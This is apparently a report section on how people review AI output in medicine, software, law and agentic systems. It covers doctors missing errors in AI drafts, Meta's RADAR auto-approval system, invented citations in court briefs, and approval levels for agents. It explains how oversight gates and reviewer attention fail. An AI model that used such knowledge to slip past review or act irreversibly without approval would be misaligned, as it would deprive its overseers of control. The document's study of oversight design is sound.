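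Editing can also remove information. In a South Korean study, six emergency doctors each wrote notes on 50 cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Independent doctors scored the notes out of 5, and the urgent care journal JUCM gives the averages. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones on completeness (4.23 against 4.03) and correctness (4.38 against 4.20), but the unedited drafts were the most complete, at 4.34. The doctors may have cut unnecessary details. They had written up every case about an hour before editing the drafts, so practice may explain some of the improvement over the handwritten notes.

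A pass mark for summaries should start from a list of what every summary must contain, such as new and stopped medicines, allergies, test results still to come and the date of the next appointment. An evaluator can check each item against the record and count a missing one as an error. This will help evaluators catch some omissions, but not the omission of an important fact that nobody thought to put on the list.

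Overall ratings are a poor substitute for such a list. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared the two for 100 hospital stays. Raters liked both kinds equally, even though the AI versions were more likely to contain errors. Most of those errors could have done little harm, and the researchers suggest using the AI versions after human review.

### Replies to patients

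Many clinics let patients write to their doctor online, and some now have AI draft the reply. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors check these drafts. In a simulation, 20 primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

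In real clinics, doctors seem more sceptical. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Doctors in live pilots seldom used the drafts, and nearly always edited the ones they did use. The drafts tended to be longer than doctors' own replies, and measured time savings were inconsistent, although many doctors felt less burdened. This resembles the case of the translators who misjudged how much time post-editing saved them.

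Doctors in the pilots edited drafts often, but they might still have missed the errors in the simulation, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften the greeting while leaving a wrong dose in place. Correcting mistakes also takes time, the main point of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), on a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors. If correcting a draft saves no time, a doctor may do better to write the reply from scratch, as a translator would with very poor raw output.

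Light review would suit a reply about opening hours or the status of a prescription. For medical advice, the reviewer has no original to compare the draft with, only the patient's question, the record and their own medical knowledge. If someone asks for a stronger painkiller for a headache, the draft may be polite and correct but fail to ask whether the headache came on suddenly, which can be a sign of bleeding in the brain. In a full review, the doctor would first have to decide what the answer should cover, and the pass criteria should include whether the draft asks the necessary questions.

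### Software

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026 they had done so, and the total number of pull requests had tripled, partly because more people were submitting them. The number of reviewers had grown by only 50%.

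| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests also grew. If the share without human review rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, the number without human review rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The record doesn't show whether reviewers read those pull requests carefully or only glanced at them.

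Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix for the same project than a new feature, though this is only a rough sign that the change worked. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, but the company seems to have slipped into lighter review because its reviewers ran out of time, not because anyone had decided which changes were safe. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and monitoring the code that people no longer read.

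The decline in human review is less clear in open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations. About 80% of pull requests without signs of AI had a human review, and the rate for those with such signs was typically 8 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific contributors probably caused most of it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed much heavier automation, the review rate fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% before AI agents were in use.

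Few developers use AI to decide which changes to review. In the survey *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% used it to choose which changes deserved their attention and 13% to choose between pull requests, while 79% used it to understand a pull request or guide their review. The survey found no support for the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing so much AI-written code.

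#### Graded review at Meta

Meta has built something close to graded review for code. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RADAR, which assigns each code change to no human review, human review after the change goes live, or ordinary review beforehand.

A code change must pass several tests to skip ordinary review. Some code always needs human review, including code that falls under financial reporting law. For other code, a program estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. By default, only the safest 5% of changes written by people move on to the next test, compared with the safest 50% from AI tools with a good record. Finally, a language model reads the change and must rate its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher that it contains only safe types of edit, such as removing unused code. Any sign of risk sends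 the change to a human reviewer.

Meta also keeps a separate record for each set of instructions for its AI coding tool. Each set must have caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and the tool can use it to put through only a limited number of changes a day. Translation buyers need a separate count like this for each kind of work, and Meta has enough volume to make its counts informative.

RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 into use. Developers undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and incidents were one fiftieth as common. But RADAR chose the safest changes for itself, so these rates don't show that it reviews better than people do. Adams and colleagues give an example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would be 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause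 an incident (60/10 divided by 40/90), even if nobody reviewed either group.

A fairer test would randomly send half of the changes that qualify for automatic approval to human reviewers. If the reviewed half caused as many incidents as the other half, Meta would have good evidence that human review adds little to safety for such changes. It would also need to check whether the code remained easy to maintain, since reviewers do more than prevent incidents.

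A pass mark for code can use automated tests, which are the closest equivalent to the source text in translation. But tests check only what their author thought of. If the same AI writes the program and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both, much as a translation model and its judge can misread the same term. Someone should write down what the program must do before the AI starts. If the program handles money or personal data, a person should at least read the tests.

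### Legal drafts

Court cases offer unusually clear examples of light checks that failed. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT to research a passenger's claim against an airline, and the resulting brief cited court decisions that did not exist. The colleague who signed it had checked only for flow and large grammatical errors. Like post-editing for readability alone, this check missed the invented cases because they read well. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

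*Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) shows why review by a second AI is not enough either. A lawyer in California had ChatGPT improve some briefs, ran them through other AI programs to look for errors, and filed them without reading the final text. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 quotations from court decisions were invented. Many were attributed to real cases, so looking up the case names would not have exposed them. The appeals court fined the lawyer $10,000.

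The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material. It had more than 500 entries by late 2025 and has kept growing. It can't show how often AI-assisted briefs contain inventions, because nobody counts the briefs without them and some inventions must go unnoticed. But opposing lawyers have a strong motive to look up the cases a brief cites, so courts probably discover these errors more often than hospitals discover theirs.

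The remedy is for the lawyer to open every cited decision, find the quoted words and read enough around them to see whether the decision supports the point. This is tedious but reliable. Checking 30 citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. Checking only a sample is not enough, because if one of the 30 is invented, a lawyer who checks ten has only a one in three chance of finding it.

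Citations in an AI-drafted legal brief are easier to check than most AI output because a reviewer can compare each one with the original source. There is no original for the brief as a whole, so a lawyer can verify every citation and still miss a recent decision that defeats the argument but that the AI never mentioned. A light review could require zero unsupported citations, which may be enough for an internal memo that a colleague will use as a starting point. Anything that goes to a court also needs someone to search for what the AI left out.

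### When an AI agent acts

A reviewer can correct a translation before anyone reads it. But an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as writing text, may delete a database or pay an invoice before a reviewer sees anything. A reviewer who reads the log the next morning may be too late to recover the money.

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, offers four levels of human involvement:

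| Level | What the person does |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps and can take over at any time |
| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps or failures |
| Agent operates, human observes | May audit the actions afterwards |

IMDA recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending messages and making payments. Agents should also refuse to act by default if the approver can't be reached. This default is sensible for payments but would be strange for weather alerts, where delay can kill.

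Asking for approval too often is also dangerous, because people start to click without reading. Suppose an agent asks 200 times a day and a supervisor spends ten seconds on each request, about 33 minutes in total. If the agent asked only about the ten actions that were irreversible, the supervisor could spend more than three minutes on each in the same total time.

Organisations can also make more actions reversible. Some of Meta's automatically approved changes wait for a set time before they go live, and a person can reject them in the meantime. An agent could hold emails in a drafts folder for an hour before sending them, or move files to a bin instead of deleting them. Light review after the agent acts then becomes much safer.

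Permissions need limits, just as lightly edited texts need labels, because either may later be used for a purpose the reviewer did not consider. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for that command or project. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, the agent can request approval again. This helps, but a permanent approval still depends on software detecting when the purpose has changed.

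### Matching review to probability and severity

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission proposed a more general method in 2020, before chatbots were common. Its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* describes three arrangements: a person makes each decision with advice from the AI, supervises the AI and steps in when something goes wrong, or has no part in individual decisions. An organisation chooses among them by considering how likely harm is and how severe it would be.

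In one example, an online shop recommends food to its customers. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer decides whether to buy, so no person needs to check it. The ride-hailing company Grab also chose to allocate trips without human involvement. It makes more than 5,000 allocations a minute, and a poor one seldom endangers anyone. Suade, which sells financial reporting software, kept people in control because a mistake could be expensive and interpreting the results takes expertise.

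This follows the same reasoning as sorting translations by harm, and has the same difficult case. As AI improves, many outputs move into the category where harm is severe but unlikely, for which PDPC prescribes no level of oversight. A reviewer who finds an error in every tenth output stays alert, but may stop looking if only one in a thousand has an error. For rare, severe errors, checking the few details where an error would be dangerous separately is better than asking someone to read everything.

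The grid also leaves out whether a reviewer could find the error. PDPC mentions only in a note that organisations may consider whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful and whether the harm is reversible, but these factors deserve more prominence. A severe error that no reviewer can see is a reason to redesign the task or not use AI for it, because a reviewer would add cost without catching the error.

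### The objection that human review gives false assurance

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) makes a broader case against relying on reviewers. After examining 41 policies, Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. Requiring it anyway can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift the blame from the agency that bought it to the employee who approved its output. Green would make agencies show that human oversight works before they rely on it.

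The clinical studies support much of this. If doctors miss two thirds of the errors in draft messages, a doctor's signature is weak evidence that a message is safe. But the doctors in the paediatric trial removed 82% of the unsupported statements, so their review did help. Whether review gives false assurance depends on the type of error, and an organisation can find out only by comparing the raw drafts with the final versions and counting the errors that remain.

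IMDA suggests two warning signs that are easier to track: reviewers rarely reject or change anything, or they respond very quickly. Both are worth tracking, but a low rejection rate can also mean that the AI makes few errors. If 2% of its outputs are wrong, even a perfect reviewer has a 13% chance of finding nothing to reject in 100 outputs. Reviewers who know about the measure can also make a few pointless changes to look attentive. Planted errors, like those used to check translation reviewers, are harder to game and show what share of each type of error reviewers catch.

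Reviewers also need enough time and authority to act on what they find. If a clinic gives its doctors 30 seconds per message and then blames them for the errors they miss, Green's objection applies in full. The clinic should have to record how much time it allowed, so that an investigator can tell whether a doctor was careless or had an impossible workload.
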